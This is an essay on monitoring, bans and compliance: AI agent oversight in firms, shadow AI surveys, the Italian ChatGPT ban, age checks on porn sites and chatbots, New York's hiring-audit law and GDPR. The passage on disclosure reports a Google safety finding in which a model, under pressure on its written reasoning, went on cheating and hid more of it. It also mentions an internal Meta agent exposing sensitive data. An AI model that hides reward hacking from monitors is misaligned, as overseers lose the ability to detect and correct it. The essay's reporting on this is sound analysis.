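Srikumar and Nguyen recommend that companies monitor their riskiest agents heavily and the others lightly. An agent that summarises meeting notes needs much less attention than one that checks loan applications for compliance. Network security took a similar approach when recording all traffic became impossible, and engineers may now log one packet of data in a thousand.

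The bank could apply the same idea to individual cases. Suppose a fifth of its new clients, such as companies with complicated ownership, account for four fifths of the violations. If the bank logs everything but runs the automated checks only on those 200 cases, it gets about 11 alerts a day instead of 50. Its daily cost falls from $1,960 to about $470, and it still catches about 1.3 violations a day, compared with 1.6 before.

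However, anyone who learns how the bank sorts its cases can try to look low-risk. Checking a random 5% of the other 800 cases would cost about $75 more a day. It would find only about four violations a year, but a rise in that number would be a sign that the bank had set its low-risk cutoff in the wrong place.

Whoever controls the money often decides what a company monitors. Srikumar and Nguyen say the choice depends on engineering budgets rather than risk, and compare this to a hospital that chooses which patients to monitor by the price of the sensors. Legal departments have some say, but Diana and colleagues describe them as reluctant to obstruct AI. Staff are typically told to consult them about anything involving a client, and the firm accepts the risk for everything else.

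A company that approves its own AI agents relies on staff to classify their own projects. A team that honestly reports that its agent will deal with clients must wait for legal review, while a team that describes a similar agent as an internal drafting aid can start at once. The company could reduce this problem by classifying agents by what they can technically do, such as send messages outside the company or move money, because it can verify this without asking the team.

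More agents would then fall into the top tier than a few years ago. According to Srikumar and Nguyen, tools that let agents act directly, by editing files, running code or making payments, made up 27% of the tools agents used in November 2024 and 65% in February 2026.

Some critics think companies should rely less on monitoring agents and more on limiting what they can do. If a bank's onboarding agent can read a credit file but cannot open an account, the bank has less to monitor. Srikumar and Nguyen agree that such limits matter but point out that they stop only the failures someone has foreseen. In March 2026, an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it.

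### When staff use their own tools

Suppose 20 employees want the same AI tool, which would save each of them three hours a week. They lose 120 hours in total if approval takes two weeks and 1,560 if it takes six months, even if the review itself needs only a few days of work. While they wait, each of them could use a free chatbot on their phone. Researchers call the use of AI without an employer's approval "shadow AI".

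*From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026) draws on interviews with managers and executives at 27 Australian organisations in communications, energy and water between December 2025 and April 2026. All but one described unapproved AI use as common. One interviewee blamed five-year planning cycles, and others pointed to the price of approved tools or to old databases that those tools could not handle. Staff used public chatbots mainly to draft documents and look things up. They were rarely malicious, interviewees stressed, but they uploaded engineering drawings, spreadsheets and commercially confidential material.

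The exception was an organisation that had blocked unapproved tools early and comprehensively. Its managers reported seeing no use of them, which is some evidence that a firm block can work, though they may not have known what staff did on personal phones. None of the interviewees had seen staff running unapproved agents, as opposed to chatbots. They may have missed some, and this may also have changed since the interviews. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), published in November, presents a program for finding such agents on company computers.

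*Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care* (Petersson, Irgang and colleagues, 2026) found similar motives among physicians. The study analysed written answers from 357 physicians who used AI, collected in the winter of 2023–24. Some consulted ChatGPT through personal accounts for a second opinion on a diagnosis or help with paperwork, and said this made up for gaps in their hospitals' systems. The survey excluded non-users, so it does not estimate how common this is.

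A ban on generative AI that merely inconveniences sighted employees may cause blind colleagues who obey it to fall behind. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) reports interviews with blind and low-vision software professionals, some of whom worked for companies with such bans. One explained that finding a chat message during a meeting could take a long series of key presses while colleagues waited. Another described having to choose between hiding their AI use and working more slowly. Three used generative AI anyway on their own laptops.

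### What the surveys measure

The largest academic survey is the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025). Its workplace sample included more than 32,000 workers in 47 countries, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events* page. When asked "How do you access AI tools used for work?", 70% of those who used AI chose free public tools and 42% chose tools their employer provided. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

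Using a free tool isn't necessarily against the rules, so the survey also included questions about how often people had done specific things at work. In response, 48% said they had uploaded company information to a public AI tool, including those who answered "rarely", and 34% said they had done so at least sometimes. Another question found that 56% had used AI at work without knowing whether it was allowed.

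A survey of 518 healthcare professionals in December 2025 produced a much lower figure, perhaps because it asked directly about unauthorised tools. Wolters Kluwer's *Shadow AI* reports that 17% admitted to using one, while another 40% had encountered one at work but not used it. Wolters Kluwer sells AI tools to hospitals, so it has an interest in the subject. Among care providers with more than five years' experience who had used unapproved tools, Wolters Kluwer (2026) found that 42% wanted to work faster, 29% were curious, and 23% said the tools did more than the approved ones. These results give less support than one might expect to the idea that people use unapproved tools because the approved ones are bad.

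In the Melbourne survey, 67% of employees who said their organisation had banned generative AI admitted to behaviour such as uploading company information to public tools. The figure was 56% where a policy guided its use and 33% where there was no policy. The University of Melbourne and KPMG conclude that outright bans may be ineffective.

These figures can't show that, because companies may ban AI after their staff have already misused it, as Samsung did in 2023 when employees uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot. Firms with a lot of confidential data are also more likely to ban AI and to have something worth leaking. And employees can't break an AI policy if their company doesn't have one.

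Another problem is that the percentages cover only employees who use AI. Suppose that at a firm with no policy, 60 employees use AI and 20 of them (33%) upload company data. The firm then bans AI, and most of the careful users stop, leaving 24 users, of whom 16 upload data. The rate has doubled to 67%, as in the survey, although the number of people uploading data has fallen by a fifth. The ban would have reduced uploading slightly, but most of the AI use it stopped would have been harmless.

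In the survey, 27% of employees never use AI at work, and 14% of these said one reason was that AI tools were not approved or allowed. This group, about 4% of all employees, complies by forgoing AI at work entirely, and the figures on misuse don't include them.

### Before and after a ban

A better test follows the same population before and after the rules change. Italy's data protection authority created the conditions for one when it blocked ChatGPT on April 1, 2023, over privacy concerns. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) used data on other EU countries to estimate what would have happened in Italy without the ban, then compared that estimate with what did happen.

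On the first working day of the ban, Italian search interest in virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52.2 points on a scale of 0 to 100. The effect faded over the next three days, as one would expect if people found a VPN and stopped looking. Over the working week, about 9% more Italians than expected used Tor bridges, which are hard-to-block entry points to an anonymous network. Use of ordinary Tor connections barely changed.

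The ban clearly pushed some people towards workarounds, but the data don't show how many of them reached ChatGPT or how many others gave it up. The ban was also national, and an employer has more control than a government over the devices its staff use. In a later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), Kreitmeir and Raschky note that many organisations prohibit VPNs and Tor on their machines, so most of the evasion probably happened on private devices and home networks. An employer that blocked a chatbot might likewise see use of it disappear from the company network without knowing how much had moved elsewhere.

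Workarounds also make a ban's effects harder to measure. *Beyond Code* (2025), another study of the Italian ban, notes that people who evade it still count as banned in the data, which makes the ban's effects look smaller than they are for people who comply. The study limits this problem by looking only at the first week, before many users had time to find a workaround.

### Disclosure and faster approval

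A company relies partly on its staff to tell it how they use AI. In the Melbourne survey, 61% had avoided revealing when they used it. Disciplining people who admit to using AI would give others a good reason to keep quiet, and the company would lose its cheapest source of information about which tools to approve.

Penalising what an AI model discloses can similarly reduce disclosure without reducing misconduct. In *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Cheng (2026) quotes a Google safety report on a small training run that put pressure on a model's written reasoning. The model used 61% fewer words associated with cheating, but the share of cheating it left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, and signs of cheating in its solutions rose by 26%.

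Giving staff a good approved tool seems a more promising way to make their AI use visible to the company again, though the evidence is incomplete. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces and found that employers' encouragement, in-house models and training increased the use of chatbots. This doesn't show whether workers replaced unapproved tools with approved ones or used both. In the Australian interviews, staff kept using unapproved tools after approved ones arrived, partly out of habit and partly because they found the approved tools less capable or harder to get.

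A randomised trial could settle the question. In a field experiment in 2023 and 2024, 66 large firms gave randomly chosen workers access to Microsoft's Copilot so that researchers could see how their working patterns changed. A company could run the same kind of trial, count visits to unapproved tools from its network, and survey workers anonymously about their use of such tools on personal phones.

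Approving tools faster also carries risks, particularly when the tools affect people other than staff. Rader and Brownstein (2026), in *Shadow AI and the Limits of Institutional Agility*, agree that doctors turn to unauthorised tools when hospitals are slow, but warn that speed without public trust can backfire. They cite a data platform that England's health service bought from Palantir. The service credits the platform with about 110,000 additional patients treated in operating theatres, but roughly 60,000 people withdrew their records over about four months in mid-2026. A health minister linked the surge in withdrawals to press coverage of Palantir's role.

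## Age checks on websites and chatbots

An employer that bans a chatbot can rarely tell whether its staff have switched to another one. Researchers can test for displacement more directly with laws that make porn sites check visitors' ages. Some sites obeyed these laws and others ignored them, so researchers can compare traffic to the two groups.

### What a check asks for and what it costs

Asking visitors to tick a box saying they are over 18 does not satisfy these laws. Sites usually hire a specialist company that asks for a photo of an identity document, a credit card, or a face image from which software estimates the visitor's age. Some companies estimate age from an email address instead. *Age Assurance Online* (2026), from KGI, a research institute at Georgetown University, points out that visitors must trust this company with their data even if they have never dealt with it.

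That trust can be misplaced. The *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) by Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, describes a breach at a contractor for the chat platform Discord that may have exposed the identity photos of about 70,000 users. The contractor used these photos to review appeals from people trying to correct a mistake about their age.

Software cannot reliably tell a 17-year-old's face from an 18-year-old's. Ofcom therefore recommends a "challenge age", like the one used by shops that ask anyone who looks under 25 for identification. This lets fewer teenagers through, but young adults then have to prove their age a second way.

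Many adults refuse stricter age checks. In an online experiment with 1,635 people, 99% completed a tick-box check to see R-rated content, 86% completed an email check and 51% completed a face scan. Only 23 to 27% would show government identification, whatever the researchers promised about participants' data, so that check kept out about three quarters of people who were entitled to enter.

The checks are cheap. Ofcom estimated a median price of about 6p per check among the companies it questioned, and most of those that reported set-up costs had spent tens of thousands of pounds. Losing visitors can cost much more. Suppose a free site has 100,000 regular visitors, each worth 20p a month in advertising. If half of them accept a check, the site pays £3,000 for the checks but loses £10,000 in revenue every month. It may also have to pay to check the same person repeatedly, because private browsing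 makes returning visitors hard to recognise, and 52% of people who watch pornography online told Ofcom they always use it.

Smaller sites are much less likely to have age checks. Ofcom grouped about 200 popular porn sites by traffic and found that around 90% of the busier ones had checks, compared with 25% or fewer of the less busy ones. This may be because of the cost, or because operators of small sites expect the regulator not to notice them.

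### The American and British laws

Louisiana's age-verification law, the first in the United States, took effect in January 2023. It applies to websites where more than a third of the material is pornographic and sets fines of up to $5,000 a day. *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026) counts 25 states with such laws by January 2026. The Supreme Court upheld the Texas version 6–3 in June 2025. Lawfare notes, however, that courts have blocked some state laws aimed at social media and app stores.

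Pornhub, the largest porn site, blocked all visitors from most of these states instead of checking their ages. It stayed open in Louisiana, where the state's system could confirm that a visitor was over 18 without revealing who they were. XVideos, whose owner is in the Czech Republic, kept operating without age checks. A scan by Georgia Tech researchers found low compliance among adult sites in Georgia and Texas.

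Britain's Online Safety Act covers both dedicated porn sites and social media that allow pornography. Its main age-check duties took effect on July 25, 2025. The 32 services that Ofcom examined completed more than 69 million checks by the end of that year.

### What people searched for after the US laws

*Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2025) uses Google data to compare searches in states with age-verification laws against an estimate of what would have happened without them. The basic method, synthetic control, blends several states without the law in proportions chosen so that the blend matches the affected state's past searches. Researchers use a blend because a single neighbouring state's searches might already have been following a different trend. The gap that opens between the state and the blend after the law begins is the law's estimated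 effect. For searches for Pornhub in Louisiana, the blend was about 31% Alabama, 16% Oklahoma and 15% Maryland, with smaller shares of other states. To study all the affected states together, the paper uses a related method that estimates the trends statistically.

They also preregistered the study, publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance. This makes it harder to pick whichever method gives the most striking result, though they later departed from the plan in some ways, such as dropping several search terms.

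| Search term | Change over the first three months |
|---|---|
| Pornhub, which mostly blocked visitors | −51% |
| XVideos, which ignored the laws | +48.1% |
| VPN | +23.6% |
| "Porn" | +4.3% |

Pornhub started with about three times as many searches as XVideos, so the first two changes do not cancel out. Out of 400 searches for the two sites before the laws, about 300 would have been for Pornhub and 100 for XVideos. After the laws, there would be 147 for Pornhub and 148 for XVideos. XVideos gained only about a third of the searches Pornhub lost, and the total fell by 26%. The two sites make up roughly 40% of the market, so some of the missing searches may have gone to other sites.

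Lang and colleagues repeated the analysis with different dates, methods and groups of states, which produced 3,200 estimates. The results had the same direction in every version that dated the effect from when a law came into force. The exceptions all came from versions that dated it from when a legislature passed the law, often months before anything changed for visitors.

Pornhub stayed open in Louisiana, where the age check was relatively private, but searches for the site still fell by about 35 points on Google's 100-point scale, close to the 34-point average for all the states. Searches for VPNs rose by only 3 to 5 points in Louisiana, compared with 13 across all the states. A private check may therefore drive away as many visitors as a complete block while sending fewer of them to VPNs, but this is one state, and its VPN estimate is imprecise.

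Search data cannot show whether the laws protected minors, because Google does not report searchers' ages. They also leave out people who use bookmarks or type in a site's address. A Texan whose VPN makes them appear to be in California is not counted in the Texas figures, so some of the apparent fall in searches may be evasion.

### Where the viewing went

*Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) avoided several of these problems by using browsing records from about 550,000 computers and phones between 2022 and 2024. The records came from software that the owners had agreed to install, so a visit counted towards the right state even when someone used a VPN.

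Of every 100 hours people spent on the 25 most popular porn sites before the age-check laws, about 50 were on sites that never restricted access. After the laws took effect, about 30 of the other 50 hours stayed on the restricted sites, 10 moved to unrestricted ones and 10 stopped. Time on Pornhub fell by 54%, while time on its two largest non-compliant rivals rose.

Brown and colleagues attribute the 30 hours to VPNs, but they could not observe VPN use directly. They counted all the time that remained on restricted sites, including any spent by people who had passed an age check. They expect this group to be small, because Pornhub accounted for most of the time on restricted sites and usually offered no check. For the same reason, their results are better evidence about blocking a site than about checking its visitors.

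The records omit private browsing and come mostly from desktop computers, whereas most people visit porn sites on phones. They also cover only adults, and the indirect evidence about minors is mixed. People aged 18 to 24 cut their viewing less than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because more of them used VPNs. But viewing on desktop computers fell more in households with children than in those without, which could mean that some children stopped watching.

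### Britain after July 2025

XVideos introduced age checks in Britain, and its traffic fell. Milmo (2025), in *Traffic to most popular porn sites plunges as age checks introduced*, reports that daily visits to Pornhub dropped from 3.6 million to 1.9 million in the two weeks after July 24, and that visits to XVideos fell by the same proportion, 47%. XVideos's gains in the United States therefore seem to have come from ignoring the law while its main competitor withdrew.

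Ofcom found that estimated daily visits from Britain to about 21,000 adult sites fell by roughly a third. The number of people using a VPN each day rose from 1.2 million to 2.2 million. Viewing probably fell by less than traffic did, since the data exclude anyone who turned on a VPN before browsing. It is unclear how much less, because people also use VPNs for privacy and security.

Ofcom also followed 17 porn sites that never added age checks. Ten gained visitors, and one went from nearly 10,000 a day to about 25,000, but average traffic across the group stayed broadly stable. This is much less displacement than the American searches suggest, perhaps because all the largest British sites had checks, so people had to look harder for an alternative.

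### Whether some displacement is acceptable

Supporters of age checks can reply that the laws will have achieved much of their purpose if fewer children see pornography casually, even if determined teenagers still find it. Ofcom's *Children’s Passive Online Measurement* (2026) gives this argument some support. It tracked the devices of 701 children aged 8 to 14 between October 2025 and March 2026. In a month, 8% visited a porn site, and about half of those visited only sites with checks. Of all the visits, 87% lasted less than 30 seconds, so many probably ended at an age check.

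Five of the children who visited porn sites had also visited them in an earlier round of the study, before Pornhub added age checks. Their combined visits to Pornhub fell from 122 to 8. But one, a 14-year-old boy who had previously used only Pornhub, now visited 25 porn sites, and his total time on them rose from 26 minutes to an hour. He spent nearly half the hour on a single site without age checks.

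About 4% of the children reached an unchecked site. Ofcom cannot say whether this is an improvement, because it changed its methods between the two rounds. The study does not include anyone aged 15 to 17. Displacement could make things worse for the children who still reach unchecked sites, if those sites carry more illegal or extreme material than the ones they left.

The amount of displacement also depends on enforcement. By July 2026 Ofcom had investigated the providers of 88 adult sites, and 73% of the sites had added checks or blocked British visitors. It had fined seven providers a total of about £4.4 million. In the United States, Florida sued XVideos only after the period Brown and colleagues studied, so their estimates come from a time when sites could ignore the law with little risk.

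Ofcom estimates that people in Britain visit about 20,000 porn sites, far too many to investigate one by one. Search engines may be a more practical target. In May 2026, a third of the first-page Google results for general pornography searches led to sites that neither checked ages nor blocked British visitors. Google and Microsoft's Bing have agreed to look for ways to make such sites harder to find. Some people propose having phones and computers send sites a user's verified age, which would make VPNs less useful for avoiding checks. But Brown and colleagues point out that a site that ignores the law could ignore that signal too.

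### Chatbots

AI companies have begun to separate adults from minors, and some also require identity checks for access to powerful models. *AgeKey and the Potential Emergence of American-Style Age Verification* (Jones and Morell, 2026) describes OpenAI's plan to allow erotica in ChatGPT for verified adults. It also reports that Character.AI, which offers conversations with invented characters, decided to start age-gating its companion product for under-18s.

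Some AI services already fall under the British rules on pornography. Itai Tech, one of the companies Ofcom fined, ran a site that used AI to make nude images from photos of clothed people. MLex's *UK visits to porn sites fall by a third* (2025) reports that Ofcom expects providers of generative AI to update their risk assessments whenever they release new features.

California's 2025 law on companion chatbots requires operators to give extra protection to users they know are minors, such as regular reminders to take a break, but does not itself require an age check. An operator that checks ages therefore takes on duties that a competitor avoids by not checking.

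OpenAI mainly estimates the ages of ChatGPT users. In January 2026 it began to infer them from signals such as how long an account has existed and what time of day its owner is active. If the result is uncertain, the account gets the under-18 settings. Adults given those settings by mistake can restore full access by sending a selfie to Persona, an identity-checking company.

Even a fairly accurate system would restrict many adults. Suppose 100 of a chatbot's 1,000 users are minors, and the system recognises 80 of them but also misclassifies 5% of the adults. It then restricts 125 people, of whom 45 are adults. If about half of these adults refuse a face scan, as in the R-rated experiment, about 22 will accept a chatbot meant for teenagers or go elsewhere.

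Estimation also misses some minors. Ofcom has serious doubts about similar systems on social media, some of which may have failed to identify large numbers of children. These systems need to observe new users for a while before they can estimate their age, and a child may see harmful material in the meantime.

The American results for porn sites may not carry over to chatbots. A VPN does little to hide a user's age when the company estimates it from the user's behaviour. Leaving is also harder when a chatbot can draw on months of past conversations. But someone who does leave can run an open-weight model at home, where no company estimates the user's age and no regulator can require a check.

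## New York City's bias audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to have some hiring tools audited for racial and sex bias every year and to publish the results. Job applicants usually can't tell whether software scored their application, or whether the employer should have had that software audited. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced the law since July 5, 2023, but few employers have published an audit. Honest employers may have stopped using these tools, others may have ignored the law, or the law may cover fewer employers than its supporters expected.

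### Which tools need an audit

The law applies to software that uses machine learning or similar techniques to score, rank or classify people who have applied for a job or are up for promotion. It covers only jobs done at least part of the time at an office in the city, and remote jobs attached to an office there. Software that only transcribes interviews or finds people to invite to apply is exempt.

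The DCWP's rule, reproduced with City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021), narrows this further. An employer needs an audit only if it relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way.

An employer that gives the software's score 40% of the weight in its decisions and two interviews 30% each needs an audit. A second employer that buys the same software but weights the score and the two interviews equally doesn't need one, as long as the score never overrules the interviewers. An applicant could get the same score at both companies, and nobody outside them would know the weights.

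An employer that meets the test must hire an independent auditor or rely on an audit commissioned by the software's vendor. It must post a summary of the results on its website and notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before it uses the software on them. Fines are at most $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. But an employer can keep using a tool that does badly in its audit. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) explains that the law requires no particular action in response to the results, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

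### How to calculate an impact ratio

The audit's main result is the impact ratio, which compares how often different groups get through. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give a simple example. If 100 men and 100 women apply, and the software advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women, the ratio for women is

0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8.

Under a long-standing rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring method disadvantages a group, though not as proof of illegal discrimination. Auditors must calculate ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two.

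If the software scores candidates instead of choosing who advances, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss bias at the top of the list. For example, if 100 men and 100 women apply and half of each group scores above the median, the ratio of the two shares is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 15 of them are men, the ratio of women's interview rate to men's is 0.33.

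One person can change a small group's ratio a lot. In the city's own worked example, software selects 7 of 17 Native American women and 52.2% of white men, which gives a ratio of 0.789. If it had selected one more of those women, the ratio would have been 0.90. Auditors may therefore leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, but the audit may then contain no results for the smallest groups.

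Many applicants don't state their sex or race, and auditors aren't allowed to guess. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women advance, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.84. If another 20 women had left the question blank and none of them advanced, the true ratio would be 0.70. Gerchick and colleagues examined 116 published audits and found that such missing data could often hide a ratio below 0.8.

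### Who pays for the audit

The employer is legally responsible for the audit, but the vendor can commission one and share it with customers. An employer may rely on a shared audit if it contributed its own hiring data or is using the tool for the first time. If a hypothetical audit cost $20,000, a vendor with 100 customers could recover it by charging each $200, while an employer that built its own software would pay the full amount. A vendor could also spread the cost over customers outside New York, even though the law doesn't apply to them.

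Sharing an audit saves employers money but can hide a bad result at one of them. Suppose one employer advances 450 of 900 men and 450 of 900 women, while another advances 50 of 100 men and only 20 of 100 women. The second employer advances women at 0.4 times the rate of men, but the ratio in the combined data is 0.94. The city doesn't approve auditors, so whoever commissions the audit also chooses and pays the auditor.

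### A search of 391 employers

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 Cornell University students look for audits and notices as a job applicant might. In October and November 2023, the students searched the websites of 391 employers and the employers' pages on two job sites, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The sample came mainly from companies that had hired Cornell graduates, so the results apply more to professional jobs than to jobs in shops or warehouses. The students didn't submit applications, so they would have missed notices that employers sent only to applicants.

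| Employers | Number checked | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With job openings in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without openings there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both, but Wright and colleagues could not conclude that the others had broken the law. An employer with nothing on its website might not use hiring software, or might use it in a way that doesn't require an audit. It might also be waiting for an auditor, have hidden a bad result, or never have heard of the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't.

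They also emailed employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. Some of the others may have posted audits that the students couldn't find, since the emails turned up two reports the search had missed.

By early November 2024, after the law's first year, Gerchick and colleagues had still found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. They contrast this with an industry estimate that more than 98% of these companies use software to manage applications. The comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because some of that software only stores applications and some of the companies may not hire in New York.

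Applicants have little chance to favour employers that comply. In Akerlof's market, a guarantee helps honest sellers only if buyers can see it, but the students often failed to find the documents even after clicking through an average of 17 or more pages. The audits they did find had too little explanation to help an applicant decide, and didn't cover how fair the employer's human recruiters were.

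Software vendors may have more to gain, because they can use a good audit to win customers who worry about discrimination claims. Within a month of the law taking effect, Wright and colleagues had found 19 audit reports, five of which came from vendors that had no legal duty to publish them.

### The Comptroller's audit

New York's State Comptroller audited the DCWP's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The results, published in December 2025, were poor. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of test calls about hiring software to the city's 311 hotline never reached the DCWP. The DCWP reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems.

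Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that those 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published audits. Employers that had posted nothing were not on the lists, so the review could only get employers into trouble if they had tried to comply. Some of the 17 potential problems concerned the auditor's independence or the quality of the data, which reviewers could see only because the employer had published an audit.

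The DCWP relied mainly on complaints and received very few. This is unsurprising, since applicants who don't know that software rejected them have no reason to complain about it. Wright and colleagues believed that the department could not investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that it could. The Comptroller's reading seems more plausible, because the law doesn't require a complaint before enforcement.

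The DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to route complaints properly and review audits more carefully. But according to Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells bias audits, it declined to set up a process for finding violations that no one had complained about, or to investigate all 17 potential problems.

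The city has since become more ambitious. Samuel Levine, who ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, now heads the department, and the mayor has given it more money and staff. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine's strategy for AI emphasises enforcing existing laws. In November 2026, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* advised companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. A separate city law passed in December 2025 orders a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees but doesn't cover private employers.

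### Publishing a bad result

An employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.7 has to publish evidence that a rejected applicant could use in court. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *NYC Releases FAQs on Automated Employment Decision Law*, warned that published results could lead to discrimination lawsuits. An employer that publishes nothing avoids this risk but can be fined, in theory up to $547,500 a year.

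Suppose an audit costs $20,000, and that publishing a bad ratio adds a 3% chance of a lawsuit that costs $1 million, or $30,000 on average, while publishing a good one adds no legal risk. Complying then costs an employer $20,000 if its ratio is good and $50,000 if it is bad. The table compares these costs with the expected fine for not publishing, assuming the city always imposes the maximum.

| Chance of a fine | Expected fine | Employer with a good ratio | Employer with a bad ratio |
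|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $5,475 | Stays silent | Stays silent |
| 5% | $27,375 | Publishes | Stays silent |
| 10% | $54,750 | Publishes | Publishes |

Moderate enforcement would therefore produce a public record of mostly good results, even if many tools did badly. The published audits fit this prediction. Wright and colleagues found only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a related study believed that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Another employer took down a report showing ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though possibly because it had stopped using the software in New York.

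Under Local Law 144, an employer with a bad ratio can publish nothing without attracting suspicion, because outsiders don't know which employers needed an audit, and most of those that publish nothing may have nothing to publish. If everyone knew who needed an audit, publishing nothing would look suspicious. Employers with ratios of 0.95 would publish them to stand out, those with 0.85 would follow so as not to look worse than they were, and soon only the worst results would be missing.

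Applicants can still sue an employer that hasn't published an audit, and an audit that the employer paid for and hid could look worse if it came out in court. The source of the legal risk has also changed since Wright and colleagues wrote in 2024. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) describes a June 2026 federal memo arguing that enforcing rules against practices that merely have unequal effects is contrary to federal employment law. Employers may therefore worry less about federal agencies, but private lawsuits continue, including cases against the software vendors Workday and Eightfold.

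### Were honest employers driven out?

There is some direct evidence that the law made employers stop using these tools. One company told Wright and colleagues that it used hiring software elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City, to comply with the law. Others may have reduced the weight they gave to the software's score until they no longer needed an audit. This would legally avoid the cost, and perhaps be a good outcome if it made recruiters think harder about each applicant, but a bad one if they were more biased than the software.

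But weak enforcement probably explains more of the silence. An employer willing to break the law could keep using the software, publish nothing and expect no fine. Only an employer that took the law seriously had to choose between paying for an audit, changing how it hired and giving up the software. So the costs fell mainly on compliant employers, even though there is little sign that many of them gave up the software.

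Stricter enforcement would provide a better test, especially if researchers could get vendors' records of which customers switch off scoring for New York jobs. If employers posted many more audits and kept using the software, weak enforcement would have been the main problem. If they switched off scoring in New York but kept it in other cities, the cost of the audit or the fear of lawsuits would be driving them away from the software. Researchers would also need to know how much weight employers gave the scores, because an employer could leave the software on but avoid the audit by relying on the scores less.

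## What European privacy law did to the firms that complied

So few New York employers published audits that researchers could learn little about how the law affected those that complied. There is far more evidence about the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on May 25, 2018 and affects more than 20 million firms. Economists have measured what it did to apps, websites, data storage and advertising, whereas estimates of what the EU's newer AI rules cost are still largely projections.

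### What the law requires

The GDPR covers any information about an identifiable person, including an IP address, and binds firms outside the EU that serve people there. A firm needs a legal ground, such as consent, to use this data. It must keep the data secure, record how it uses them, report breaches, and correct, delete or hand over a person's data on request. Some firms must also appoint a data protection officer. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater.

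Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024) explain in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* that some compliance costs, such as a data protection officer's salary, are largely fixed. The costs of security, customer requests and liability for a breach rise with the number of records a firm holds. Survey estimates of the cost of compliance range from $1.7 million for small and medium-sized businesses to $70 million for large ones. The higher figure is about 40 times the lower one, but a multinational can have thousands of times the revenue of a small business, so the small business probably pays a larger share of its revenue.

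### A million apps leave Google Play

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps on Google Play, the main app store for Android phones, from 2016 to 2019. About 100,000 apps used to disappear each quarter, but the figure jumped to 600,000 around the time the GDPR took effect. The number of apps available fell by about a third, from 2.8 million at the end of 2017 to under 2 million a year later. New app launches fell by 47%.

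Most of the apps that left had few users, and together they accounted for about 3.3% of usage. Apps that asked for sensitive information, such as the phone's location or contacts, were more likely to leave, with 29.7% leaving within a quarter compared with 15.6% of other apps.

A law that removes intrusive apps at twice the rate of other apps changes the mix less than one might expect. If half of 1,000 apps ask for sensitive information, about 148 of them leave along with 78 of the others, and the intrusive share falls only from 50% to 45%. Asking for sensitive information is also a poor sign of abuse, since a map app needs its user's location to work.

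Some developers who took the law seriously withdrew apps or held them back. Janßen and colleagues surveyed 650 German app developers in 2019 and found that one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey did not include developers who had left the business.

### The apps nobody made

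Janßen and colleagues worry more about the apps that never appeared than about those that left. Developers can see when an existing app has few users, and withdrawing it does little harm, but they have to guess whether a new app will succeed. If success were pure luck, hits would fall in proportion to launches, whereas developers who could predict success perfectly would drop only the apps that were going to fail. The results were closer to pure luck, because the number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, nearly as much as launches overall.

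Janßen and colleagues used a model of how people choose apps to estimate that users would eventually lose 32% of the benefit they get from apps if developers can't predict at all which apps will succeed. The loss drops to 17.5% if developers can predict success slightly, an assumption that better fits the counts of successful apps. If success is unpredictable but apps are much closer substitutes than estimated, the loss is about 13%.

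They put the main estimate at about $29 per user per year and compared it with the value of better privacy. The average app asked for 0.1 fewer sensitive permissions after the GDPR. With 45 apps per user, and at most $2.50 a year for each permission avoided, the gain is

45 × 0.1 × $2.50 = $11.25.

This comparison leaves out most of what the law is for, including better security and the right to have data deleted, so it cannot show that the GDPR did more harm than good.

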